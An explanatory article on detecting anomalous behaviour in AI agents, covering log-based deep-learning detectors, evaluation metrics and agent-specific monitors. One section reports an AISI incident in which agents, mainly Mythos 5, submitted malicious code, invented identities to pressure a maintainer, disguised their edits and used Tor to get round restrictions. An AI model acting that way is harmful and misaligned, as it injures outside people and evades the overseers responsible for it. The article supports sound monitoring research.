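# Detecting anomalies in AI agent behaviour and predicting it with deep learning

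## What counts as anomalous behaviour in an AI agent?

Anomaly detection for AI agents means learning how an agent usually behaves and raising an alarm when its behaviour departs from that. An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing actions, usually calls to software tools such as a file store, an email account or a code interpreter, and reading their results. Most agents today run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text. One task may take a handful of actions or several thousand, and people rarely read the full record. They leave most of it to a monitor, which is any system that reads an agent's record and raises alarms. Some monitors are LLM judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to judge whether something in the record is wrong. Others are neural networks that engineers train on records of past behaviour.

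### Runs, steps and records

An agent in a company's accounts department might read an invoice, look up the supplier in the company's register, ask a manager to approve the amount, and pay. Each action and its result together form one step, such as looking up the supplier and getting back the register entry. All the steps on one invoice make up a run, which some researchers call a trajectory or a trace. The part of a run that has happened so far is a prefix.

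Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) put this in symbols in *TraceAegis*, a detector for agents that use tools. Before step t the agent has a history h_t = (a_1, o_1, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1}), where each a is an action and each o is the resulting observation. The next action is a_t = π(h_t, G, T), where G is the objective, T is the set of tools and π is the agent's policy, which turns a history into an action. In a language-model agent π is the model itself, and nobody can read it as a set of rules, so a monitor has to work from the actions and observations. The record may contain more, depending on who keeps it. A developer may log the agent's instructions and written reasoning, while a company that rents the agent may get neither. Liu and colleagues therefore record at a gateway between the agent and its tools, which captures each tool's inputs and outputs, in order.

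The monitor compares new behaviour with a baseline, a model of normal behaviour. An anomaly is behaviour that is improbable under the baseline. The monitor calculates an anomaly score, which measures this improbability, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. How well this works depends a good deal on what the baseline covers. Liu and colleagues consider a run abnormal if the order of its tools does not fit past runs, or if the content of its steps is inconsistent. An invoice agent that pays before it asks for approval has the order wrong. If the agent reads a bill from a paper merchant and then looks up a caterer, it uses its tools in the right order but for two different suppliers. A baseline built only from the names of the tools would miss this inconsistency.

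### Unusual, failed, unauthorised and harmful

People who worry about AI agents mostly care about damage and broken rules, but the definition of an anomaly includes neither. Because it is easy to confuse anomalous behaviour with harmful or rule-breaking behaviour, four properties need to be distinguished.

A run is unusual when it departs from the baseline. Suppose a long-standing supplier moves abroad and sends its first invoice in Norwegian kroner. The agent calls a currency converter it has never used before, asks for approval twice because the amount changed overnight, and pays the right sum. A good monitor should give this run a high anomaly score even though nothing is wrong with it.

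A run fails when the agent does not accomplish the task. For example, the invoice agent might give up because it cannot read the total on a badly scanned page. If that happens every day, such failures are part of the baseline and the anomaly score stays low.

Behaviour is unauthorised when it goes beyond what the agent has permission to do, even if the agent is technically able to do it. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for every payment, but the payment tool does not enforce the rule. If the agent pays a genuine bill without requesting approval, it completes the task but acts without authority. If it has skipped approvals since it was installed, the behaviour is unauthorised but not unusual.

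Harmful behaviour leaves somebody worse off. A fraudster who has got into the supplier register replaces a real supplier's bank details with their own and sends an ordinary-looking invoice. The agent reads it, looks up the supplier, asks a manager for approval, gets it and pays the fraudster. Every step matches thousands of earlier runs, so a monitor that compares this run with the baseline finds nothing unusual.

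An anomaly score therefore measures the first property directly and the other three only to the extent that they coincide with it. That extent has to be found by experiment and can differ between agents.

### The AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

A recent case shows why companies and governments want such monitors. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a routine exercise on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent must solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute tested seven models on two ranges in a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet,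 directed at real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five.

In the most serious run, the agent targeted a public open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It submitted malicious code and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. Willison (2026), a software developer, describes on his weblog a timeline from AISI's technical report that covers 34.5 hours. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases it had been narrowly avoided.

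Nobody was watching these runs as they happened. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on the code-hosting site GitHub. Staff then stopped all the runs within about an hour. This was a case of anomaly detection, but it was general security monitoring that picked up the unusual network traffic, so an agent that had not needed Tor might have gone on for longer.

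Here too, the four properties do not all occur together. The actions were unusual, at least in the traffic they produced. The attacks failed and, as far as anyone knows, caused no harm. As for authority, the agents did not break out of their sandbox, the closed environment that separates them from the institute's other systems, and nobody had specifically told them to leave the open internet or its users alone. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, in which an agent uses access it already has to act far beyond its task, and contrasts it with a containment failure, in which the agent defeats the controls around it. Access controls alone do little against an authority failure because the access is legitimate, so catching one depends more on the person or system reviewing the run.

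The institute's caveats limit how much can be concluded from the episode. There were only a few runs, under permissive conditions. In some of them a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules, although other agents misbehaved with correct instructions. It is also unclear to what extent the agent believed its targets were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that last point in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its own earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then resumed the worst run just before the agent submitted its code. With 16 such edits Mythos 5 still attacked in every sample, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. Adding a section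 that told it not to attack cut the attacks to three in 25 samples. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would hurt real people. An agent's opinion about what is allowed is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what it does.

### Origins in intrusion detection

The approach is much older than language models. In 1987 Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection, the task of noticing that somebody has broken into a computer system. Her model keeps a historical profile of each user, compares new log entries with it, updates it when necessary and reports whatever does not fit. Users are hard to profile because they do many different things and change their habits. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead. A running program obtains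 files, memory and other resources from the operating system through system calls, and the researchers found that the order of these calls over short stretches was highly consistent. They defined a program's normal behaviour by the short patterns of calls it produced in ordinary operation. They also described a trade-off that still applies to every baseline. Defining normal too narrowly produces many false alarms, while defining it too broadly lets attacks go undetected.

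*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) gives a small example. The normal record is open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, mmap. A sliding window of three calls yields four distinct sequences, which form the baseline. If the sixth call changes from read to mmap, two of the five windows in the new record match nothing in the baseline, and each differs from its nearest normal sequence in one position. The number of differing positions is the anomaly score. On real print jobs from 77 machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with sequences of ten calls, the method gave about one false alarm per hundred jobs. When the researchers built the baseline from the first 700 jobs in order, six false alarms remained. Three of those came from a missing system file that had probably stopped the job from printing, which an administrator would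 have wanted to know even though there was no intruder. For this reason, the researchers distinguished normal behaviour from legal behaviour. A program that runs out of disk space and executes its error code is behaving legally, because its programmers allowed for this, but not normally. The researchers also conceded that the method would miss an intruder who used another person's password, a case much like the fraudulent invoice.

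### Detection, forecasting and what a monitor learns from

Detection means judging whether a run, or its latest step, is odd. Forecasting means using the steps so far to predict what comes next, or how likely the run is to end badly. If the invoice agent has looked up the same supplier four times and received four different addresses, a detector may flag the repeated look-ups, while a forecaster may estimate a 70 per cent chance that the next step will be a request for approval and a 30 per cent chance that the run will end in a wrong payment. An odd run can end well, as the Norwegian invoice did, and a run can drift towards a familiar sort of failure through steps that each look ordinary. For a forecaster, it also matters how long before the failure or harm the first alarm comes, because a correct warning that arrives after the bank transfer is useful mainly for auditing.

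Monitors also differ in their training data, and some are trained only on normal runs. Engineers collect runs that they believe to be sound, fit a baseline to them, and treat departures from it as suspect. This method needs no examples of misconduct and can in principle catch kinds that nobody has seen before, but it also flags harmless behaviour that is new. The training runs must also be free of attacks, because any attack among them becomes part of the baseline. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the attack they were testing for in their normal data only because it required a thousand print jobs in quick succession, and their system never handled more than 200 in a day. They could not have ruled out an unknown attack this way.

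The alternative is to train a network on runs that someone has labelled good or bad. The network learns what distinguishes the two groups, so it can ignore foreign currencies and flag skipped approvals. However, it needs enough bad runs to learn from, and it may do poorly on problems that do not resemble them.

What counts as normal varies from place to place. When Hofmeyr and colleagues recorded the same printing program at two universities, the two baselines shared only 141 sequences, which made up 40 per cent of the smaller baseline and 29 per cent of the larger. Even so, both detected the test attack almost identically. Normal behaviour also changes over time, for example when a developer updates the model inside an agent. This is called drift, and it can suddenly turn sound runs into anomalies.

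### Measuring a monitor

Evaluating a monitor requires a definition of a bad run. A bad run might be failed, unauthorised or harmful, and a monitor that finds most failures may find hardly any fraud. Suppose the company defines a bad run as one that makes a wrong or unapproved payment, and people check 1,000 of the invoice agent's runs by hand. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
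|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad runs | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good runs | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of all runs that are bad, is 50 in 1,000, or 5 per cent. Recall, the share of bad runs that the monitor flags, is 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate, the share of good runs that it flags, is 38 of 950, or 4 per cent. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 40 of 78, or about 51 per cent. So about half the alarms are false, even though the monitor flags only 4 per cent of good runs.

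Plain accuracy, the share of all runs that the monitor classifies correctly, is 95.2 per cent here. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 95 per cent, so researchers who study rare events usually prefer other summaries. One is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 for the table is 0.625. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it weights them equally, though a company may care more about one than the other. Hofmeyr and colleagues would rather miss an intrusion than raise a false alarm, because they argue that further layers of defence can catch what one layer misses. If three independent monitors each miss a fifth of bad runs, all three will miss fewer than one in a hundred, but their false alarms add up. This argument holds only if the layers are independent, and monitors trained on the same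 records may well miss the same runs.

All these figures except the base rate depend on the threshold. Lowering it raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually reduces precision. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall for every possible threshold, and the area under it summarises the monitor's performance as a single number, with a maximum of 1. A monitor that assigned scores at random would get an area close to the base rate, about 0.05 for the invoice agent. An area of 0.4 would therefore be much better than random here, but worse than random in a test where half the runs were bad. Many studies report the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. Random scoring gets 0.5 on that measure whatever the base rate, so the two areas are not comparable.

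Error rates also depend on whether a study counts runs or steps. A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of good steps will, if its errors are independent, raise at least one false alarm in about 18 per cent of good 20-step runs. The 1998 study deliberately mixed the two units. It counted each flagged sequence from a legitimate job as a false positive, but counted an intrusion as missed only if the method flagged none of its sequences.

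A base rate of 5 per cent is high for serious misconduct, and precision falls as the base rate falls, even when recall and the false-positive rate stay the same. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, passed 9.2 million of them to its Claude model for a second review, and found four incidents, all of which it already knew about.

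## How does a neural network learn what normal behaviour looks like?

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic with adjustable numbers called weights. To learn a baseline, it needs each step of a run as a list of numbers, a task to train on using normal runs, and a measure of its errors, called the loss. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. The monitor then has the network perform the same task on new runs, and larger errors give a higher anomaly score. Researchers developed most of these methods for computer logs, following early work on system calls, and have only recently tried them on AI agents.

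### Turning a step into numbers

The simplest encoding gives each kind of event a code. For example, a parser can turn the log line "Took 0.61 seconds to deallocate network" into the template "Took * seconds to deallocate network", where the asterisk replaces the part that varies. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017), a detector for computer logs, feeds each template to the network as a one-hot vector. If the system has 29 templates, the vector has 29 positions, with a 1 in the position for that template and 0 everywhere else. For an AI agent, the code might combine the name of the tool with whether the call succeeded.

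Codes discard everything else about the step. A payment of 90 euros to a regular supplier gets the same code as a payment of 90,000 euros to a stranger. Codes also don't show how similar two steps are, so "look up supplier" is as far from "search suppliers" as from "delete supplier". An event that never occurred in the training data has no code, and engineers usually group all such events as "unknown", which can be a large group. When Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2026) re-tested several detectors on logs from the Blue Gene/L supercomputer in *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection*, 1,222 of the 2,746 templates first appeared in the later part of the record, which they had set aside for testing.

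Someone also has to decide how finely to divide events. Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, found that the F1 of one detector, LogAnomaly, ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 on the Blue Gene/L logs, depending on which of four parsers was used to divide the logs into events. Agents make this easier in one way, because a tool call already consists of a name and a set of arguments. But an agent with a command line can do almost anything through that one tool, so giving all its commands the same code would be close to useless.

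Some detectors add up the codes for a run to get a count vector, which records how often each event occurred. Count vectors lose the order of events, so paying before approval looks the same as paying after it.

Word weights keep more of the text. The usual scheme, TF-IDF, gives word w in a step the weight

weight(w) = (occurrences of w in the step) × log(N / n_w)

where N is the number of steps in the training data and n_w is the number that contain w. For the invoice agent, "invoice" gets a weight near zero because it is in nearly every step, while "kroner" gets a high one. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, a system that warns of failing agent runs, turn the text of each step into 4,096 such weights for single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Most of the word order is lost, synonyms count as unrelated, and words outside the training vocabulary disappear.

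Learned embeddings deal with the synonyms. A small network reads a body of text and learns to give similar vectors to words that occur in similar surroundings. Xiao and colleagues then combine the vectors φ(w) of the words in a template t into one vector:

e_t = Σ IDF(w) φ(w) / Σ IDF(w)

Here IDF(w) is the rarity factor from the formula above, and both sums run over the words in the template. A new tool called "fetch supplier" may now get a vector close to that of the familiar "look up supplier". Embeddings handle exact values poorly. Two bank account numbers may get almost the same vector, or none, although swapping one for the other may be all that a fraud involves. Embeddings also depend on their vocabulary. Of the 1,222 late templates in the supercomputer logs, 418 contained no word that the embedding had learned, so each became a vector of zeros.

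### Predicting the next step

DeepLog treats a log as if it were a language and learns to predict the next event. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. The network reads the last h events and gives every possible next event a probability. If the event that actually follows is e_t, its probability is

p_t = P(e_t | e_{t−h}, …, e_{t−1})

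The loss is the average of −log p_t over the training data, so training raises the probability the network assigns to whatever came next in normal operation. With h = 3, the log 22, 5, 11, 9, 11, 26 gives three training examples. The network has to predict 9 from 22, 5, 11; 11 from 5, 11, 9; and 26 from 11, 9, 11. The correct answers are already in the log, so nobody has to label the data.

The same quantity makes a natural anomaly score for a step, often called its surprise:

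s_t = −log p_t

With natural logarithms, a step with probability 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and a step with probability 0.01 has a surprise of 4.61.

Du and colleagues use a cruder rule. DeepLog ranks all possible events by probability, accepts the observed event if it is among the top g, and flags a whole session if any event falls outside the top g. They chose ranks because several continuations can be normal. After an attempt to connect to a machine, for example, the next log entry may be either a connection or a wait. Their default is g = 9, so in a log with 29 templates the rule accepts almost a third of them at every point. A rank doesn't measure how improbable an event is, so an event with a probability of one in a million passes if it ranks ninth. And if an agent had fifty reasonable next steps with a probability of 2 per cent each, the rule would reject 41 of them.

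The codes omit the values inside a log line, so DeepLog also trains a separate neural network for each template to predict the numbers in the next line of that type and the time since the previous one. It raises an alarm when the squared error is well outside the range found on held-out normal data. When the researchers deliberately slowed a network connection at two points during a test on cloud software, the neural networks flagged both slowdowns. A similar network could monitor the amounts that an invoice agent pays. It would not help with account numbers, because it doesn't matter whether one is larger than another.

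DeepLog's best-known result comes from the HDFS log, a record of the Hadoop file system running on more than 200 rented machines. Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions, less than 1 per cent of the total, and reported an F1 of 0.96. In the same experiment, a plain table of how often one event follows another scored 0.94, so the neural network added little.

### Filling in a hidden step

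Guo, Yuan and Wu (2021), in *LogBERT*, set the network a different exercise. They hide a random share of the events in a normal sequence and train the network to fill the gaps from what comes before and after. For this they use a transformer, a network that relates every item in a sequence to every other and is also the basis of today's language models. For N training sequences with M hidden events each, the loss is

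L_mask = −(1/N) Σ_j Σ_i log P(hidden event i of sequence j | the visible events)

where j runs over the sequences and i over the hidden events. To check a new sequence, LogBERT hides events at random again. It counts a hidden event as anomalous if the real one is not among its top g guesses, and flags the sequence if there are more than r such events.

Looking at the events both before and after an event can reveal an anomaly that seems normal from one side alone. On three computer logs, LogBERT's F1 was between 3.6 and 5 points (out of 100) higher than DeepLog's. But DeepLog scored 77 on HDFS in these tests, compared with 96 in its own paper. That difference is much larger than the one between the two methods, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

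Predicting hidden events works better on finished runs than on live ones, because the newest step has no later events to predict it from. LogBERT also hides events at random, so if it hides three in ten, it tests a single bad event only 30 per cent of the time. Repeating the check with other events hidden can catch more, but it takes more computing.

### Reconstruction, distance and matching

An autoencoder compresses its input x, which may describe a step or a whole run, into a shorter vector z and then tries to rebuild the input from it. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

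z = f(x), x̂ = g(z), score = ‖x − x̂‖²

The short vector z can't hold every detail of a run, so a network trained on normal runs learns to keep the patterns that recur in them. It should reconstruct inputs with other patterns less accurately. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical technique much older than deep learning, works the same way but captures only linear relationships. If z is too large, the network can copy any input, including anomalies, and if it is too small, the network distorts long normal runs as well. An autoencoder may also reconstruct a bad run quite well when the run consists of familiar parts.

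One-class methods leave out the rebuilding. The network turns each run j into a vector h_j, and training pulls the vectors of normal runs towards their average c:

L_one-class = (1/N) Σ_j ‖h_j − c‖²

The score of a new run is its distance from c. The network can bring this loss to zero by giving every run the same vector, but then it can't distinguish one run from another. LogBERT combines a one-class loss with its hidden-event exercise, and Guo and colleagues tested each alone. With only the one-class loss, F1 was 4.6 out of 100 on HDFS and about 50 on the other two logs. Adding the one-class loss to the hidden-event exercise raised F1 on HDFS from 78 to 82 and made little difference on the other two logs. A single centre also fits some agents badly. If an agent handles invoices in the morning and travel bookings in the afternoon, its normal runs form two clusters, and c lies in the empty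 space between them.

All these methods compare a run with earlier runs, and none of them checks whether the run suits the task. If somebody asks an agent to book a train and it pays an invoice instead, every step may look normal. Contrastive training is meant to catch this. One network turns the task into a vector a, another turns runs into vectors of the same length, and the loss for one example is

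L_contrast = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

where d is distance, p is the run that belongs to the task, n is a run from some other task, and m is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the right run is closer than the wrong one by at least m. At test time, the distance between task and run is the score. Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, combines this loss with a reconstruction loss, so that the order of the steps counts too.

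The choice of wrong runs strongly affects what the network learns. Engineers usually take them from other tasks in the same training batch, which teaches the network to tell an invoice from a train journey but much less about telling a correct payment from an incorrect one. If two invoices land in the same batch, the loss even trains the network to separate each task from the other's run, which would nearly have suited it.

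### From step scores to a run score

A next-step predictor scores each step, but the company usually wants to assess the whole run. In this example, which uses invented probabilities, the invoice agent completes one normal run and one in which it changes the supplier's bank details.

| Step | Normal run | Probability | Surprise | Altered run | Probability | Surprise |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
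| 1 | Read invoice | 0.9 | 0.11 | Read invoice | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Look up supplier | 0.8 | 0.22 | Look up supplier | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Ask for approval | 0.7 | 0.36 | Change bank details | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 4 | Pay | 0.9 | 0.11 | Pay | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Mean | | | 0.20 | | | 1.53 |

The altered run stands out clearly because its mean is more than seven times as high. If the same two odd steps occur in a run of 40 steps whose other 38 have an average surprise of 0.2, the total is 38 × 0.2 + 4.61 + 1.20, or about 13.4, and the mean falls to 0.34. A harmless run in which every step has a probability of 0.7 has a mean of 0.36, so it scores as more anomalous than the fraudulent run.

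Averaging over a run of n steps hides a single bad step because each step contributes only 1/n of the result. The same happens when engineers average the embeddings of all the steps before scoring. Advani blames this for the poor performance of standard detectors on averaged embeddings of agent plans, where F1 was between 0.53 and 0.69.

Taking the maximum avoids dilution, so the altered run scores 4.61 at any length. But the score then depends only on the least typical step, whether or not it is harmful. If the agent calls a currency converter for the first time and the network gives that step a probability of 0.005, the surprise is 5.30, which is higher than for the changed bank details. Long runs also cause more false alarms, because they have more chances to contain such a step. DeepLog has the same drawback because it flags a whole session if it rejects one event.

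Adding up the surprise is no better by itself, since an ordinary 40-step run totals 8.0 and the short altered run only 6.1. Quality-control engineers have long used a running sum that subtracts an allowance k at every step and never drops below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − k)

With an allowance of k = 0.5, ordinary steps keep the sum near zero, and the two odd steps raise it to about 4.8 wherever they occur in the run. The sum also detects a series of mildly odd steps. Five consecutive steps, each with a probability of 0.2, raise it to about 5.5, although the surprise of each step is only 1.6. However, an unfamiliar but legitimate task also raises the sum. Twenty steps with a surprise of 0.8 each bring it to 6.0. The right allowance for one kind of task may therefore be wrong for another.

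### Clean data, coverage and a stable agent

Whichever score the monitor uses, this kind of baseline is only as good as the runs used to build it. Those runs should contain no misconduct and should cover the normal behaviour that the monitor will encounter. The agent should also keep behaving as it did when engineers collected the runs.

Clean data is easy to get in experiments. *Multi-Scale One-Class Recurrent Neural Networks for Discrete Event Sequence Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) draws its training data from sequences already labelled normal. Le and Zhang tested what happens when the labels are wrong. With 1 per cent of anomalies left in the training data, the F1 of LogAnomaly, a next-event predictor like DeepLog, fell from 0.915 to 0.897 on HDFS. Two networks trained on labelled normal and anomalous sequences lost more than a third of their F1 when 1 per cent of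 the labels were wrong. Next-event prediction seems fairly tolerant of a little contamination, probably because a few anomalous sequences barely change probabilities learned from thousands of normal ones.

Clean runs are harder to identify with language-model agents, because an agent can complete its task in a forbidden way. Huang and colleagues checked 265 successful runs of customer-service agents in a simulated shop against five rules for using its tools, and 21 (8 per cent) broke at least one. Training on all the successful runs would include those 21 in the baseline.

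The old log results make the methods look better than they are, mainly because the training data covers almost every pattern in the test data. A program can print only the lines its programmers wrote, and it prints most of them in a few fixed patterns. Xiao and colleagues found only 589 distinct count vectors among the 575,061 sessions in HDFS. When they split the sessions at random, 99.95 per cent of the test sessions had the same counts as some training session. When they instead kept sessions with identical counts on the same side of the split, the average precision of an LSTM (roughly the area under the precision-recall curve) fell from 0.999 to 0.627. Unlike DeepLog, this LSTM learned from labelled sessions, but it too had to judge patterns that were absent from its training data. Logistic regression on event counts, which uses neither deep learning nor the order of events, scored highest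 of the six methods on unseen patterns, at 0.867.

In *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets*, Landauer and colleagues (2024) also concluded, after examining six of these data sets, that most of the anomalies have little to do with order and that simple techniques detect them well. *A Taxonomy of Anomalies in Log Data* (2021) attributes the good performance of methods like DeepLog to anomalies that can be detected from the log template alone, which are the easiest kind. But it also finds that deep learning detects anomalies that depend on context better than older techniques do. Those anomalies matter more for an agent whose individual steps are all permitted.

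A language-model agent repeats itself much less than a file system. It writes new arguments for each tool call, usually with some randomness, so two runs on the same task can differ, and users keep bringing new tasks. Encoding each step coarsely, such as by the tool's name alone, restores the repetition but discards the content, while a finer encoding that keeps the content makes many harmless steps look new.

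A detector trained on logs can become much less accurate when normal behaviour changes. Le and Zhang measured an F1 of 0.927 for DeepLog on a random split of the Blue Gene/L log. When they instead trained it on the first 80 per cent of the log and tested it on the rest, which is how a real monitor would have to work, F1 fell to 0.426. DeepLog still caught 99 per cent of the abnormal one-hour windows, but it also flagged 56 per cent of the normal ones, largely because it treats every new template as an anomaly. In a similar test by Xiao and colleagues, an LSTM's F1 fell from 0.946 to 0.236. Of the six methods they tested, a set of decision trees that used word embeddings did best, at 0.676, while the same kind of trees with event counts scored 0.448. On an earlier part of the log, the trees with event counts did better, so embeddings do not reliably prevent the loss of accuracy.

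To address this problem, Du and colleagues let users report false alarms, which DeepLog then adds to its training data. On the same log, with DeepLog initially trained on only the first 1 per cent of normal entries, this cut the false-positive rate from 40.1 to 1.7 per cent of normal entries. The experiment assumed that the user recognises every false alarm. If a user mistakenly reports a real anomaly as a false alarm, the network learns to accept it.

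A language-model agent's behaviour can change overnight, and a company that rents the agent may not know that its model, instructions or tools have changed. Retraining the network after each change requires a new set of clean runs. Pooling runs from many agents would make the baseline of normal behaviour depend less on any one agent, but would also make it broader.

### Results on agent runs

Huang and colleagues trained DeepLog and LogBERT on successful agent runs from four benchmarks, covering 17 agent programs and 39 language models. They scored runs by mean surprise and set thresholds meant to flag at most 10 per cent of successful runs. DeepLog flagged between 18 and 56 per cent of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. LogBERT flagged between 8 and 15 per cent, hardly more than the share of successful runs it flagged. PCA on event counts flagged every failed run in three of the benchmarks,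 but on average with less than a tenth of the run left. These figures are for detecting failure, and misconduct might be easier or harder to detect. Both neural methods probably missed some failures because they averaged surprise over all the events so far, which dilutes the effect of any single event. They probably missed others because clicking the wrong link on a web page uses the same tool, and so gets the same event code, as clicking the right one.

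## How well do detectors built for language-model agents work?

Huang and colleagues found that next-event prediction, a method borrowed from computer-log analysis, missed between 44 and 82 per cent of failed agent runs. Detectors designed for agents have much better reported results, often with an F1 above 0.9. But most of those results come from tests in which the researchers made the bad runs themselves and about half of all runs were bad.

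### Checking a run against its task

Trajectory Guard looks for runs that don't suit their task and for runs whose steps don't fit together. Advani built it from two small networks that train on a shared loss. An existing language network first turns the task and each step into vectors. The task network then compresses the task's vector from 384 numbers to 128. The other network is a recurrent autoencoder, which reads the steps in order and compresses the whole run into another 128 numbers. The loss is

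L = L_contrast + 0.5 × L_reconstruction

The contrastive part measures how well the run suits its task, and the reconstruction part measures how well the run's steps fit together. On validation data, training with both parts gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for the contrastive part alone and 0.75 for the reconstruction part alone.

Advani trained the networks on 5,752 good runs from two public collections, one of plain-language commands for businesses such as banks and phone companies and the other of structured tool calls. To make bad runs, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three unsuitable steps into good ones. In one good run, the agent checks a phone customer's roaming charges, adds international calling, upgrades a phone and transfers a landline. In the bad version, it also searches for new apps to download and checks for maintenance on phone masts.

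On a test set of 1,000 good runs and 836 altered ones, Trajectory Guard reached an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.53 to 0.69 for standard anomaly detectors. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 5 per cent of the good runs. LLM judges did about as well: Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.95 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.92. Trajectory Guard's main advantage over the judges is therefore speed. It takes 32 milliseconds per run on a graphics processor, while the judges took more than half a second.

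F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of 11 or more. Advani attributes this to the fixed size of the run's vector, which is too small for long runs, even normal ones. This is a serious limitation for agents that take hundreds of steps.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections. It flagged 86 per cent of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark, and 92 per cent of 184 failed runs from Who&When, a set of failure logs from multi-agent systems. Neither test set contained normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have had a recall of 1. Two of the LLM judges did score 1.00 on Who&When, but this test can't show whether they judged well or would flag any run. A network that flags all unfamiliar data would also have high recall. Testing on normal runs from the same source would have shown whether those were flagged too. Such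 runs exist for RAS-Eval, and *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) used 605 of them.

### Locating the faulty step

Someone who gets an alarm about a 40-step run still has to find out what went wrong. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge a run and identify the first faulty step. This training requires thousands of bad runs with the fault marked, so they made a data set called TrajBench.

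The researchers began with 34,436 good runs covering reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. In each run they chose a step, preferably near the middle, and introduced a fault there. A language model then wrote the rest of the run as if the agent had made that mistake. Because the researchers had chosen the step, they didn't have to label the fault's location by hand. About a third of the faults make the task fail, for example because the agent calls the wrong tool. Another third waste effort, for example by sending the agent into a loop, but don't affect the outcome. In the rest, the agent carries on when it should stop because the task is impossible or already finished.

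This produced 31,742 usable bad runs, which the researchers paired with their good originals. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 runs and agreed with 96.2 per cent of the labels for the type of fault and 94.5 per cent of those for its location. The labels therefore seem sound, though a company might not want an alarm for every harmless detour an agent takes.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion weights, on these runs. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 for bad runs and the F1 for good runs, rose from 0.70 to 0.82. It located the fault in 53.8 per cent of cases, while no model without this fine-tuning exceeded 9.1 per cent. To count as correct, a model had to name the right step and describe the fault in roughly the right words. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models often guessed the right step without recognising the fault.

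The TrajAD experiment shows that training helps a small model a great deal. A somewhat larger fine-tuned version, with eight billion weights, did no better, scoring 0.79. The experiment doesn't support the paper's broader conclusion that general-purpose models can't locate faults at any scale. It compared TrajAD with only four general models, the largest of which had eight billion weights, and gave them no examples of what counted as a fault. Leading models are far larger and might do much better.

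The model could also detect faults in a kind of task it had not trained on. A version trained without the simulated physical tasks scored 0.83 for detecting faults in them, compared with 0.84 for a version trained with them. It was worse at locating the faults, succeeding 38.3 per cent of the time compared with 52.5. However, the same procedure produced the faults in the training tasks and the new ones, so the model may have learned to recognise both the procedure and the faults.

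### Rules drawn from tool calls

TraceAegis, by a different Liu and colleagues, uses only tool-call records. In their example, an agent at a clinic looks up a list of symptom keywords, uses another tool to find which departments the patient should visit, and fetches a checklist from each department. TraceAegis sorts the tools into levels according to their order in good runs. The department tools share a level because the agent may call orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order. TraceAegis then divides each run into short units, such as keywords, recommendation, orthopaedics. A language model summarises similar units as a rule, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.

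TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains a unit that never occurred in the good runs. If the order is familiar, a language model checks the content against the rules. It would flag, for example, a patient with foot pain being sent to an ear, nose and throat specialist. TraceAegis needs a language model both to write its rules and to apply them.

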